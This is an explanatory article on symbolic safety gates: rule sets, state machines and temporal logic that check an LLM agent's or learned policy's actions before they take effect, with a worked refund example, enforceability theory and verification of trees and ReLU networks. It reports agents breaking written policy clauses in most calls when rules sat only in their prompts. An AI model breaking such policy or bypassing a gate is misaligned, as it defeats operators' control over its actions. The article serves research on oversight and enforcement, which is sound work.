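# Symbolic safety gates: rules, state machines and temporal logic that can be checked before use

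## What a symbolic safety gate is and what it is meant to guarantee

A symbolic safety gate is a small, explicit set of rules that determines which of a learned system's proposed actions may take effect. The learned system, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training, and nobody can tell from its parameters what it will do in every situation. The gate's rules are written in a restricted formal language, so a computer can work out before deployment which actions they will allow. Engineers have built such gates for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), for aircraft and cars, and more recently for AI agents, in which a large language model carries out tasks by calling software tools such as a payment service.

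The gate checks each action the learned model proposes before it is carried out, taking into account any record it keeps of earlier events, and allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another. In the early 1970s, security engineers described a similar mechanism, a "reference monitor" that would check every attempt by a program to reach data or a device. They required that no program could tamper with it, that no request could bypass it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse completely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, applies the same idea to AI agents. It treats the language model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an ordinary program, and places enforcement outside the model, at the point where the agent accesses files, runs commands or uses the network.

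A simpler approach is to write the rules into the model's instructions and trust it to comply. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested this on the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. Even with the policy in its instructions, the agent broke a clause in 66.3% of its calls that changed something (234 of 353). With a gate built from the same document, the share fell to 2.6% (3 of 116). The model was fairly small, at 26 billion parameters, and the first figure drops to 36.8% under a looser reading of the clause on customer confirmation, so the exact size of the gap shouldn't be relied on much.

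A better model might close some of that gap, but then compliance depends on which model is running. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) replaced the model in their customer-service tests with a weaker one. With the rules in the prompt, the share of forbidden tasks that the agent left undone fell from 94% to 45%. With their gate, ContrAgent, it stayed at 98%. The weaker agent finished fewer of the permitted tasks (68% against 90%), which a gate cannot fix.

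### Policies, predicates, traces and temporal logic

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a mapping from situations to actions, for example "when a customer reports a broken item, look up the order". A policy can be a trained network, a decision tree or a ten-line program. One in an explicit form, like the tree or the program, is a *symbolic policy*. Computer-security writers also use "policy" for a set of permissions, but "authorisation rules" is a less ambiguous name for those.

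Gate rules are built from *predicates*, yes-or-no tests on an action or situation, such as "this call is a refund of at most $42". A *trace* is the ordered record of what a system has done and observed, such as "approve, refund, refund". A *specification* is a formal statement of which traces are acceptable, such as "no message goes out after the program has read a file".

That last example comes from *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), which enforces the rule with a *state machine*. A state machine is a list of states plus a table of which events are allowed in each state and which state each event leads to. Schneider's has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the machine to the second state, where the table has no entry for sending a message. A monitor runs the machine alongside the program and checks the table before each step. If there is a matching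 entry, the step goes ahead and the machine changes state. If not, the monitor stops the program. Two states are enough however long the program runs, because the rule depends only on whether the program has read a file.

*Temporal logic* puts requirements of this kind into formulas. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic for checking programs in 1977, with traces that never end. A customer-service session does end, and the version for that case has the definitions that De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out. A formula is true or false at each step, and a trace satisfies it if it is true at the first step. Besides "and", "or" and "not" there are four operators:

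| Operator | True at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| next A | a following step exists and A holds there | next *approve*: the very next event is an approval |
| always A | A holds now and at every later step | always not *delete*: the agent never deletes a record |
| eventually A | A holds now or at some later step | eventually *confirm*: a confirmation goes out before the session ends |
| A until B | B holds now or later, and A holds at every step before that | not *refund* until *approve*: an approval comes, and no refund precedes it |

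Two of these are stricter than they sound. "Next A" is false at the last step of a trace, whatever A is, because there is no next step. "A until B" is false if B never becomes true. Rule writers therefore often want the weak forms. *Weak next* is also true at the last step, and *weak until* is also true if A holds to the end of the trace.

### The refund example

Take a customer-service agent under this requirement: the agent may issue a refund only while it holds an unused approval, and the refund uses the approval up. Let *approve* be the event in which the company's system records a supervisor's approval, and *refund* the agent's call to the payment tool. Only one event happens per step. The state machine has three states, and each cell of its table gives the state that follows:

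| Current state | after *approve* | after *refund* | after anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval held (start) | approval held | violation | no approval held |
| Approval held | approval held | no approval held | approval held |
| Violation | violation | violation | violation |

In the trace "approve, refund, refund", the approval moves the machine from "no approval held" to "approval held", and the first refund moves it back. The second refund moves it to "violation", and no event leads out of that state.

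That is what an auditor would see when replaying a log. A gate tests the proposed action on the state machine before the payment tool runs. Because the second refund would lead to "violation", the gate blocks the call, so the machine stays in "no approval held" and no money moves. The actual trace is just "approve, refund", and the agent can still seek a new approval. ContrAgent sends the agent a short message with each refusal, giving the rule and, where it applies, the action that has to come first.

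The gate can distinguish the two refund calls only because it keeps a state. The calls can be identical, including the customer and the amount, so a check that used only the current call would have to treat them the same way.

As a formula, the requirement reads:

(not *refund* weak-until *approve*) and always (if *refund*, then weak-next (not *refund* weak-until *approve*))

The first half bans refunds until there is an approval. The second half restarts that ban after every refund, until a new approval arrives. It uses the weak "next" because the ordinary one requires a following step, so a valid session that ended on a refund would break the rule. On the trace "approve, refund, refund", the first half is true because the trace opens with an approval. The refund at the second step restarts the ban from the third step, which is also a refund, so the formula is false. A program can turn any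 formula of this logic into a state machine that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula, so an author can write whichever form is easier.

Small changes to the formula change the rule. Xiao and colleagues give a formula for "refund only after a policy check" that is equivalent to the first half alone. It accepts "approve, refund, refund" because one check permits every later refund in the session. The three-state machine rejects the second refund in "approve, approve, refund, refund" because it records whether the agent has an approval, but not how many. The English sentence leaves open whether approvals accumulate, so whoever writes the machine has to decide. A company that wants them to accumulate needs a counter.

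### Interpretable, analysable, verified

People who prefer explicit rules to neural networks often call rules transparent. The word can mean any of three things, and a rule set can be transparent in one sense but not the others.

A rule set is *interpretable* if a person can follow it. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) uses a common definition, the "degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision", and adds that a tree or a list of thresholds may still not meet it. A threshold explains little if its variable is a transformed quantity with no everyday meaning.

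A rule set is *analysable* if a machine can decide questions about it. For example, a program can go through the nine cells of the table to determine whether any sequence of events gets two refunds in a row past the refund gate. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate called FORGE whose rules are in Datalog, a language from database research. Before deployment, users can check whether an "allow" rule contradicts a "deny" rule, whether a rule is redundant, and under what conditions a sensitive action would go through. These analyses may be incomplete for fully recursive rules.

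A computer can easily search a state machine with ten thousand states, but a person could not realistically read it, so a gate can be checkable by computer without being readable. Research sometimes conflates the two properties. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses the time a computer needs to answer random formal queries about a policy to support its measures of how interpretable the policy is. The two properties may well go together for small programs, but solver time is mainly evidence of how easily a computer can check a policy.

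A rule set is *verified* with respect to a stated property if someone has proved that the property holds. For the refund gate, one such property is that refunds never outnumber approvals. Write *a* for the number of approvals so far and *r* for the number of refunds. The claim to prove is that r ≤ a whenever the machine is in "no approval held", and r ≤ a − 1 whenever it is in "approval held". At the start both numbers are zero, so the claim is true. An approval raises *a* by one and leads to "approval held", where r ≤ a − 1 now holds. A refund is possible only from "approval held"; it raises *r* by one and leads back to "no approval held", where only r ≤ a is required. Other events change nothing. The gate never lets the machine enter "violation", so the property holds for sessions of any length.

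The proof covers only that property. The machine doesn't track order numbers, so an approval to refund a $20 kettle would let through the refund of a $900 laptop. The gate is readable and verified, but it probably isn't what the company wanted. Checking for this kind of mismatch between a specification and what people meant is called *validation*.

Readable rules can also contain simple mistakes. When Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from a company policy, it turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated. That included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no user could have authenticated. The rule looks fine on a quick reading, but an automatic check against the list of tools exposes the error. Such checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline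 domain and 13% for retail.

### The argument for gates

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, divides the work of making an agent's plans safe into specification (turning what people want into a formal requirement), verification (determining whether a plan meets it) and enforcement (intervening when it doesn't). Each stage can fail while the others work. The case for gates therefore rests on several separate claims, and it helps to write them out as premises.

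1. Every consequential action passes the gate. The agent has no second route to the money, such as direct access to the payments database, and no way to alter the gate itself. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for what must be in order before a high-risk AI action goes ahead, classes these conditions as assumptions about the deployment, which the rules cannot establish by themselves.

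2. The gate can enforce the requirement from what it has seen. Whether the agent holds an unused approval depends only on past events. "Every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund" is a different kind of requirement, a liveness property, and no finite record can show that it has failed. The refund rule is a safety property, whose violations all show at a definite moment.

3. People can analyse the rules in advance, with a machine's help, and so learn what the gate will do before anything depends on it.

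4. The facts and the environment model behind the rules are accurate. An *approve* event in the record has to correspond to an approval that a supervisor gave. The gate in *NOMOS* accepts facts only from tool results and from what the user says, never from the language model's own claims. Some gates also have to look ahead, and for that they need an environment model, an explicit description of the states of the world and how actions change them. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a delivery drone that the wind can push into a building. Their gates are shields, which a program computes from an environment model and a specification, and the guarantee extends only as far as the environment model is right.

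5. The rules say what people meant. If they permit a harmful action, the gate will permit it too, as the kettle and the laptop show.

6. Enough useful action remains. A gate should be *permissive*, meaning that it blocks few acceptable actions. Dantas and colleagues measure the result by the safe success rate: the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking the requirement.

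Therefore the requirement holds whatever the learned model does.

The argument is attractive because its conclusion doesn't depend on the learned model being competent, honest or resistant to manipulation. Palumbo and colleagues say they need not explain why an agent tries to send a forbidden email, as long as the attempt reaches the monitor before the email is sent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise aims to stop prohibited actions whether they come from an outside attacker, an error or a misaligned objective in the model.

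If the gate's software runs correctly, complete coverage, enforceability and accurate facts together guarantee the requirement as written. If the rules also match people's intentions, the gate guarantees the requirement they care about. Analyzing the gate in advance doesn't change what it will do, but it gives people grounds for relying on it before the first accident. The premise about useful action rules out a gate that meets the refund requirement by refusing every refund.

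## Which requirements a gate can enforce, and what richer rules cost

The argument for gates holds only if a gate can enforce the requirement from what it has observed so far. That depends on the requirement and on whether the gate can only refuse actions or can also delay them and add its own.

### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave exact definitions of both kinds of requirement. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever. A *property* is a set of runs, namely the acceptable ones. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite sequence of states and β for any infinite one. Then:

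- P is a *safety property* if, for every run σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a *liveness property* if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

Once a safety property is violated, as it is by the second refund in "approve, refund, refund", no later event can undo the violation. A liveness property can always still be satisfied, whatever has happened so far.

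Many requirements combine safety and liveness. In its strict reading, "not *refund* until *approve*" requires that no refund precedes the first approval (safety) and that an approval eventually comes (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the set of runs whose every finite opening can be continued into a run in P. This is a safety property. Let L contain every run in P and every run outside S. The runs in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite opening has a continuation in L. If an opening can be continued into a run in P, that run is in L. If it can't, all its continuations lie outside S and are therefore in L.

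### What a gate can enforce by refusing

Schneider proved that a monitor whose only power is to halt a program can enforce nothing but safety properties. The monitor watches one run, so its decision can depend only on that run. It can't see future steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so it must halt the program when the steps so far are unacceptable, even if later steps could repair them. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. A requirement that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

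The requirement "every refund is eventually confirmed" is difficult for a monitor to enforce. Right after a refund, the requirement is unmet, but one more message could still satisfy it. Halting the agent at this point leaves the refund unconfirmed, while halting it a step earlier prevents all refunds. If the monitor waits instead, the confirmation may never come.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a monitor can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a breach happens at a definite moment, but halting the program doesn't prevent the breach, since time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, halting the program does prevent it.

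Basin et al. (2012) refined this setting by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In the refund example, the gate can prevent a refund but can only observe a supervisor's approval, which arrives through the company's own system. The gate can enforce the refund rule because only a refund can break it. "No supervisor approves more than ten refunds a day" is also a safety property, but a gate in front of the agent could only report the eleventh approval.

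Ruling out more of a system's behaviour never makes it violate a safety property. Schneider points out that several monitors in a row therefore enforce all their rules together, so a company can write and maintain its rules separately. For the same reason, a gate that refuses everything passes every safety test.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

A gate can do more than halt the agent. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows what this extra power adds. In the paper, a monitor's output must always meet the requirement, and a run that already met it must come out unchanged. A monitor that can only pass an action or halt the program can meet both conditions only for safety properties. An *edit automaton* can also suppress an action, release it later, or insert one that the program never attempted.

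Suppose the gate holds back the refund call but returns a success message to the agent. When the agent sends its confirmation, the gate releases the refund and then the confirmation. If the agent never sends the confirmation, the refund is never issued. Everything that reaches the outside world then satisfies "every refund is eventually confirmed", even though that is a liveness property. Database transactions work the same way, taking effect as a whole or not at all.

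Ligatti and colleagues call the requirements that suit this method *renewal properties*. Under such a property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are acceptable. During an acceptable run, the gate therefore keeps reaching points where it can release what it has held. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

If each refund must eventually be confirmed by its number, a gate cannot enforce this by holding actions back until all refunds so far are confirmed. In the endless session "refund 1, refund 2, confirm 1, refund 3, confirm 2, refund 4, confirm 3" and so on, every refund is eventually confirmed, but at least one is always unconfirmed, so the gate would hold everything back forever. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same pattern for programs that open and close resources.

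Pretending also has practical limits. If a monitor only pretends to send an email, no reply will come. If the confirmation must quote the payment provider's reference number, the agent can't write it until the payment has happened. A monitor also can't insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't hold. Withholding probably suits changes to a company's own database much better than it suits payments and messages.

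### Four verdicts on an unfinished session

A gate has to evaluate sessions that are still going on, so it needs finer verdicts than "satisfied" and "violated". Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, proposed four verdicts for traces that continue forever. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, built state machines that compute these verdicts for sessions that end. A requirement is *permanently* satisfied or violated if no continuation can change the verdict. It is *currently* satisfied or violated if ending the session now would give that verdict but some continuation would reverse it.

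| Session so far | Refund only with an unused approval | A confirmation goes out at some point | Every refund is eventually confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | currently satisfied | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| approve, refund | currently satisfied | currently violated | currently violated |
| approve, refund, confirm | currently satisfied | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
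| approve, refund, refund | permanently violated | currently violated | currently violated |

A gate designed to avoid needless refusals blocks an action only if the action would permanently violate a requirement. The last column never contains a permanent verdict, so such a gate would never block an action because of the requirement in that column. Xiao and colleagues' gate, ContrAgent, leaves such requirements pending. At the end of the session, it reminds the agent of any that are still unmet and records a failure if the agent doesn't act.

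To make the requirement enforceable, an author can add a deadline, such as "a confirmation follows within two actions":

always (if *refund*, then next (*confirm* or next *confirm*))

After a refund, the agent has one free action. If that action isn't a confirmation, the gate then blocks everything except a confirmation. The gate can't make the agent send one, so if the agent stops at that point, the log shows a failure, because the strict "next" requires a following step. The gate couldn't enforce a two-minute deadline this way, for Schneider's reason about clocks, unless it could send the confirmation itself.

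The deadline also makes the rule stricter than the original requirement. An agent that makes three lookups after the refund and then writes a correct confirmation meets that requirement, but the gate would interrupt it.

Detecting every permanent violation as soon as it occurs would take more computation than ContrAgent uses. ContrAgent keeps a formula for what the rest of the session must satisfy, updates it after each action, and reports a permanent violation when the formula simplifies to "false". Xiao and colleagues note that the report is always right but can come late. For example, no session can satisfy "eventually *confirm*, and never *confirm*", but simplification rules alone might not reduce that formula to "false". When the report is late, the gate has already let through the action that made the violation unavoidable.

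### Secrecy

Every requirement so far can be checked one session at a time, but secrecy can't. Suppose an agent can look up whether an employee is on a redundancy list, and the person asking must not find out. The agent answers either "ask HR" or "I can't discuss that". The answer reveals nothing if both are equally likely whether or not the employee is on the list, but it reveals the secret if the agent says "ask HR" exactly when the employee is on the list.

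But the leaky agent produces only two kinds of session, and the harmless agent produces both, so no test on single sessions can accept all of the harmless agent's sessions and reject any of the leaky agent's. Schneider argues more generally that whether information flows from one variable to another in a run depends on what would have happened in other runs, which a monitor can't observe. An edit automaton can change actions, but it has the same limit because it also works on one run.

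A gate can enforce secrecy indirectly, through a stricter rule that implies it. For example, Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file keeps the file's contents out of messages, but it also blocks every harmless message the program would have sent afterward.

### From single calls to general programs

Someone still has to write a safety property in a language that a computer can analyse in advance. A richer language can express more requirements, but its rules are harder to analyse. Running a rule on one proposed action often still takes little computation. The table shows how hard the analysis before deployment is, such as checking whether two rules conflict or whether the gate could ever allow a given session.

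| Language | A requirement it adds | Cost of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Rules without memory | No refund above $42 | NP-complete for yes-no tests |
| Temporal logic on finite traces | No refund before an approval | PSPACE-complete |
| State machines | A person reviews at least every second refund | Proportional to the size of the machine, but combining machines multiplies their states |
| Counters | Refunds never exceed approvals | Decidable with one counter, undecidable with two that rules can test for zero |
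| Datalog | The approver is above the requester in the management chain, however long it is | Undecidable in general once rules are recursive |
| First-order temporal logic | Within two actions of each refund, a confirmation names the same order | Undecidable, with decidable fragments |
| General programs | Anything a computer can test | Undecidable for every non-trivial question about behaviour |

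The order only roughly follows increasing power. For example, Datalog rules can follow a management chain of any length, which first-order temporal logic cannot do by itself.

Rules without memory always give the same result for the same call. Many authorisation rules work this way, including those written in Amazon's Cedar language. A solver checks for conflicts by searching for a call that one rule allows and another denies. This search is *NP-complete*, which means that every known method takes exponential time on the worst cases. In practice, solvers can handle thousands of yes-no tests, so this is rarely a problem.

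De Giacomo and colleagues note that temporal logic on finite traces is strictly weaker than regular expressions, which describe the same sets of traces as state machines. Unlike a state machine, it cannot count in cycles. For example, a rule might require a person to review refunds number 2, 4, 6 and so on, and make review of the others optional. After a long series of reviewed refunds, whether the next one may skip review depends on whether the series has an even or odd length. A state machine needs two working states to enforce this rule, and no temporal-logic formula can express it.

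De Giacomo and Vardi closed the gap with a logic that puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators. In *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, Smith and Vardi (2025) replaced the regular expressions with state machines, which can make specifications exponentially shorter. The analysis stays in the same complexity class with both changes.

De Giacomo and Vardi list three questions about temporal-logic rules that are *PSPACE-complete*: whether any trace satisfies a formula, whether every trace does, and whether one formula implies another. Answering them tells a rule author whether the rules contradict each other, whether a rule rules nothing out, and whether a new rule adds anything. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, though the time may still grow exponentially. PSPACE-complete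 problems are as hard as any in the class.

Checking a formula against a system is easier than this may suggest, because the system is the large part and formulas are usually short. In lecture slides on the same logic, Patrizi gives a complexity that is linear in the size of the system and PSPACE-complete only in the formula.

Turning a formula into a state machine can also take a lot of time and memory. Take the rule that a refund may happen only if an approval came exactly twenty steps earlier. The formula needs only about twenty "next" operators in a row, but a machine for it has to store which of the last twenty steps were approvals, and there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities. Bauer and colleagues give an upper limit on the size of their monitors that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. ContrAgent avoids building the whole machine by using its leftover formula as the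 current state, and the computation needed for each check doesn't depend on how long the session has run.

Combining rules that already exist as state machines has a similar effect. Ten machines with three states each are easy to run side by side, but an analysis of how they interact may have to consider 3¹⁰ (59,049) combined states.

### Gates that look ahead

A check for contradictions determines whether some session satisfies all the rules, which may not be enough. For example, the two-action deadline for confirmations doesn't contradict a rule that the agent must never message a customer who has opted out, because many sessions satisfy both. But a customer can opt out right after a refund, which the gate can't prevent, and then the agent has no permitted way to confirm the refund. The only gate that satisfies both rules whatever customers do is one that refuses every refund.

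To find this out in advance, a program has to treat the rules as a game in which the customer, or the environment in general, makes a move and the system answers. The program checks whether the system has a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever moves the environment makes. Computing such a strategy is called *synthesis*. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis for linear temporal logic takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, which means growth like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. That is about four billion at n = 5 and about 18 billion billion at n = 6.

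Engineers mostly avoid the full problem. In 2006 Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar described a fragment called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification contains step-by-step rules for the environment and for the system, plus one promise, which must have the form "if the environment does certain things infinitely often, the system does certain other things infinitely often". For example, the promise could be that if the payment service keeps coming back online, the agent keeps clearing its queue. Synthesis time then grows with the cube of the number of states.

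That is a huge improvement, but the number of states still doubles with every yes-no variable. Twenty variables give about a million states, and the cube of a million is a billion billion. Good algorithms often do far better by handling sets of states together. Specifications that contain only safety properties need even less computation, proportional to the number of moves in the game. Most computed shields use specifications of this kind.

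### Counting approvals

If approvals accumulate, the refund requirement becomes "refunds never exceed approvals during the session", which no finite state machine can check.

Suppose a machine with n states could enforce this rule. Consider n + 1 sessions that begin with 0, 1, 2, and so on up to n approvals. There are more sessions than states, so two of them, with i and j approvals (i < j), must leave the machine in the same state. If j refunds follow in each, the session with j approvals is acceptable and the one with i approvals isn't. But the machine gives both the same verdict, because it processes the same refunds from the same state, so it gets one of them wrong.

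The problem goes away if the company limits the agent to k unused approvals at a time and any further approval lapses. The machine then needs k + 2 states, one for each number of unused approvals from 0 to k and one for "violation". No smaller machine would work, because m refunds in a row are allowed only if the agent has at least m unused approvals, so each number needs its own state. For k = 1 this is the original three-state machine. For k = 100 it has 102 states, which a computer can check in an instant.

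The gate can *run* without a limit like this, because a 64-bit counter would take more than 500,000 years to overflow at a million approvals a second. Schneider, whose example is a rule about a running total, also concluded that finite memory doesn't limit enforcement in practice.

The analysis is harder because nobody can check 2⁶⁴ states one by one. The argument has to cover all values at once, as the proof by induction that refunds never outnumber approvals did for the three-state gate. One counter, for approvals minus refunds, is enough here, and algorithms can determine whether a machine with a single counter can ever reach a bad state. But Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a machine with two counters can simulate any computer program if its rules can test the counters for zero, so no algorithm can answer every question about what such machines will do.

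ContrAgent avoids this by keeping its counters outside the state machine. The machine receives only the answers to yes-no tests such as "at most five refund calls so far", so it stays finite. To analyze the rules in advance, Xiao and colleagues treat each comparison as an independent yes-no variable and add facts that link them, for example that a count of at most 5 can't also be above 7. These facts only link comparisons made at the same moment. Unless someone adds that the count never falls, the analysis will also include sessions in which it drops from 8 to 4, and may miss that two rules conflict in every real session.

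### Rules about data

Actions can also contain numbers, such as amounts, speeds or temperatures. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes how to compute gates for temporal rules over such data. In one example, the environment supplies a whole number x at each step, and a learned model outputs a whole number y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is 10 or more, the current y must be at most x. Suppose x is 5 and then 10, and the model outputs 11 at the second step. The 5 requires this y to be above 9, and the 10 requires it to be at most 10, so the gate replaces 11 with 10, the only value that satisfies both rules.

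To compute the gate, Rodríguez and colleagues replace each numerical comparison with a yes-no variable and add a formula that records which combinations of answers can occur together. An ordinary synthesis program then solves the translated problem, which has a solution exactly when the original does.

A counter can't record *which* order a supervisor approved. Datalog rules have variables, so an author can write that the agent may refund order N if the record contains an approval of order N. Rules can also refer to themselves. For example, an author can define one person as above another if she manages him or manages someone above him, which covers management chains of any length.

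Applying a fixed set of Datalog rules takes time polynomial in the size of the record, so the gate can run quickly. An algorithm can also check in advance whether one rule set allows everything that another allows, provided the rules are non-recursive and use no negation or arithmetic. No algorithm can do this in every case for recursive rules. Datalog has no temporal operators. Xiao and colleagues observe that FORGE, the Datalog gate for agents, can therefore require that something has happened before an action but can't require a follow-up.

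First-order temporal logic has both variables and temporal operators, so it can express a rule such as "for every order N, if the agent refunds N, a confirmation that names N follows within two actions." But first-order logic is undecidable even without temporal operators, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936. A gate can still check such rules against what has already happened, but it is difficult to determine whether any continuation would satisfy them.

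Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026), in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)*, give the example of an agent that looks for the cheapest ticket to a concert. It bookmarks a ticket and switches only when it finds a cheaper one. The agent is then also required to end with ticket t123, which costs 100 euros. Once it bookmarks a ticket for 95 euros, this requirement is permanently violated, because the agent will never switch back to a more expensive ticket. A monitor that looks only at the past would report the violation at the end of the session. To report it immediately, a monitor has to reason about all the tickets that might still be offered.

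Questions of this sort are undecidable even with simple arithmetic. Gianola and colleagues combine state machines for the order of events with an SMT solver for the data, and identify fragments of the logic in which the method always gives an answer. One practically useful group of fragments combines linear arithmetic (sums and comparisons, with no products of variables) with lookups in a database that doesn't change during the session. Prices and order details often fit that description.

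### Gates written as ordinary programs

A gate can also be an ordinary program, written in Python for example. It could recompute the tax on an invoice and block the payment if the total is wrong, or unpack an attachment and search it for customer numbers. This is the most natural choice for many developers, but it limits what can be checked before use the most. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. Nor is there a general way to determine whether the gate will finish its check. A time limit solves this second problem if the gate blocks whatever it hasn't approved in time.

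Undecidability means that no single method can verify every gate, though a particular gate may still be verifiable. A ten-line program that keeps one counter may have a proof that fits in a paragraph, and avoiding unbounded loops makes such proofs much easier to find. With a restricted language, an author knows before writing a rule that a tool will be able to answer certain questions about it, rather than finding out afterwards as with a general program.

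## Why decision trees and programs are easier to verify than neural networks

The case for gates assumes that people can analyse the rules before relying on them. If explicit rules are easier to check than a neural network, an engineer could use them for the whole policy, so that a decision tree or a short program drives the car. Several research groups have built such policies since 2018. Their experiments give some idea of how much easier these policies are to check and how much worse they perform.

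### Checking a braking tree leaf by leaf

A decision tree is a set of yes-no tests in which each answer leads either to another test or to an action. The end points are its *leaves*. Suppose a car measures the distance to the nearest obstacle and its own speed. Its tree tests whether the obstacle is nearer than 8 m, then tests the speed, and in one branch tests the distance again. It has five leaves:

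| Leaf | Distance | Speed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 5 m | under 2 m/s | brake |
| B | 5 m to under 8 m | under 2 m/s | coast |
| C | under 8 m | 2 m/s or more | brake |
| D | 8 m or more | under 15 m/s | accelerate |
| E | 8 m or more | 15 m/s or more | coast |

The requirement is "if the obstacle is nearer than 5 m, brake". Only leaves B, D and E do something other than brake. Leaf B applies at 5 m or more, and leaves D and E apply at 8 m or more, so none of them can apply when the obstacle is nearer than 5 m. Distance and speed can take infinitely many values, but every combination belongs to one of the five leaves, so checking these three leaves proves that the tree always meets the requirement.

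A failed check is also useful because it can produce a counterexample. If the author had typed 4 m instead of 5 m in the last test, leaf B would start at 4 m, and the check would find that the car coasts at 4.5 m and 1 m/s.

Each leaf of such a tree covers a box, with one range of values per input. A program can check whether a box overlaps the region that the requirement covers by comparing a few numbers, so the work grows in proportion to the number of leaves. Some trees test combinations of inputs, such as whether the distance is less than the car travels in two seconds. Their leaves cover regions with slanted sides, so the program has to solve a small linear optimisation problem for each leaf, which is still fast.

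### Why a neural network has no short list of cases

Many neural-network policies consist of ReLU units (short for "rectified linear unit"). A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here is a network with three units that takes only the distance d and brakes if its output is positive:

output = 0.1 + max(0, d − 4) − max(0, d − 4.5) − 2 × max(0, d − 6)

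Each unit is either on or off. For any given on-off pattern, the whole formula is linear, and checking it takes about as much work as checking one leaf. But n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is 8 for this network and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for one with 300 units.

Many of those patterns never occur. In the example, d can't be both above 6 and below 4, and only four of the eight patterns are possible. Ten units in a single layer with two inputs have at most 56 patterns instead of 1,024, because ten straight lines cut a plane into at most 56 pieces. This helps less as the number of inputs and layers grows.

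Modern verifiers skip most of the cases by calculating bounds. Under the braking requirement, d is between 0 and 5, so the 6 m unit is always off. The 4 m unit outputs between 0 and 1 and the 4.5 m unit between 0 and 0.5, so the network's output is at least 0.1 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.4. This bound doesn't prove that the output is positive, as the requirement demands. It is too low because it combines the lowest output of the 4 m unit with the highest output of the 4.5 m unit, and no single distance produces both.

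So the verifier splits the problem into two cases, a method called *branch and bound*. If the 4.5 m unit is off, the output is at least 0.1. If it is on, the 4 m unit is on as well, and the output is 0.1 + (d − 4) − (d − 4.5) = 0.6. The output is positive in both cases, so the network always brakes under 5 m, and the proof took two cases instead of eight.

In the worst case, the number of splits still grows exponentially. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether any input to a ReLU network breaks a given property is NP-complete, even for simple properties. Their proof translates logic formulas into networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks that use the same idea.

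The formulas are lists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving one means deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. With one such unit per clause, the outputs add up to 0 exactly when every clause holds. Two more units per variable detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, so the verifier can exclude them. A method that verified every ReLU network quickly would therefore solve every such formula quickly, which no known method does.

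Decision trees are easy to check relative to their size, but a tree may need an enormous number of leaves to represent the same formulas. For example, a policy might depend on whether an odd number of twenty switches is on. Flipping any switch changes the answer, so every path through the tree has to test all twenty, which takes 2²⁰ (1,048,576) leaves. A ReLU network can compute the same function with about twenty units.

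### How far the verification of neural networks has come

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units in six layers, takes five numbers that describe the encounter, and scores five possible advisories. One property they checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The checks took between seconds and days, and some did not finish.

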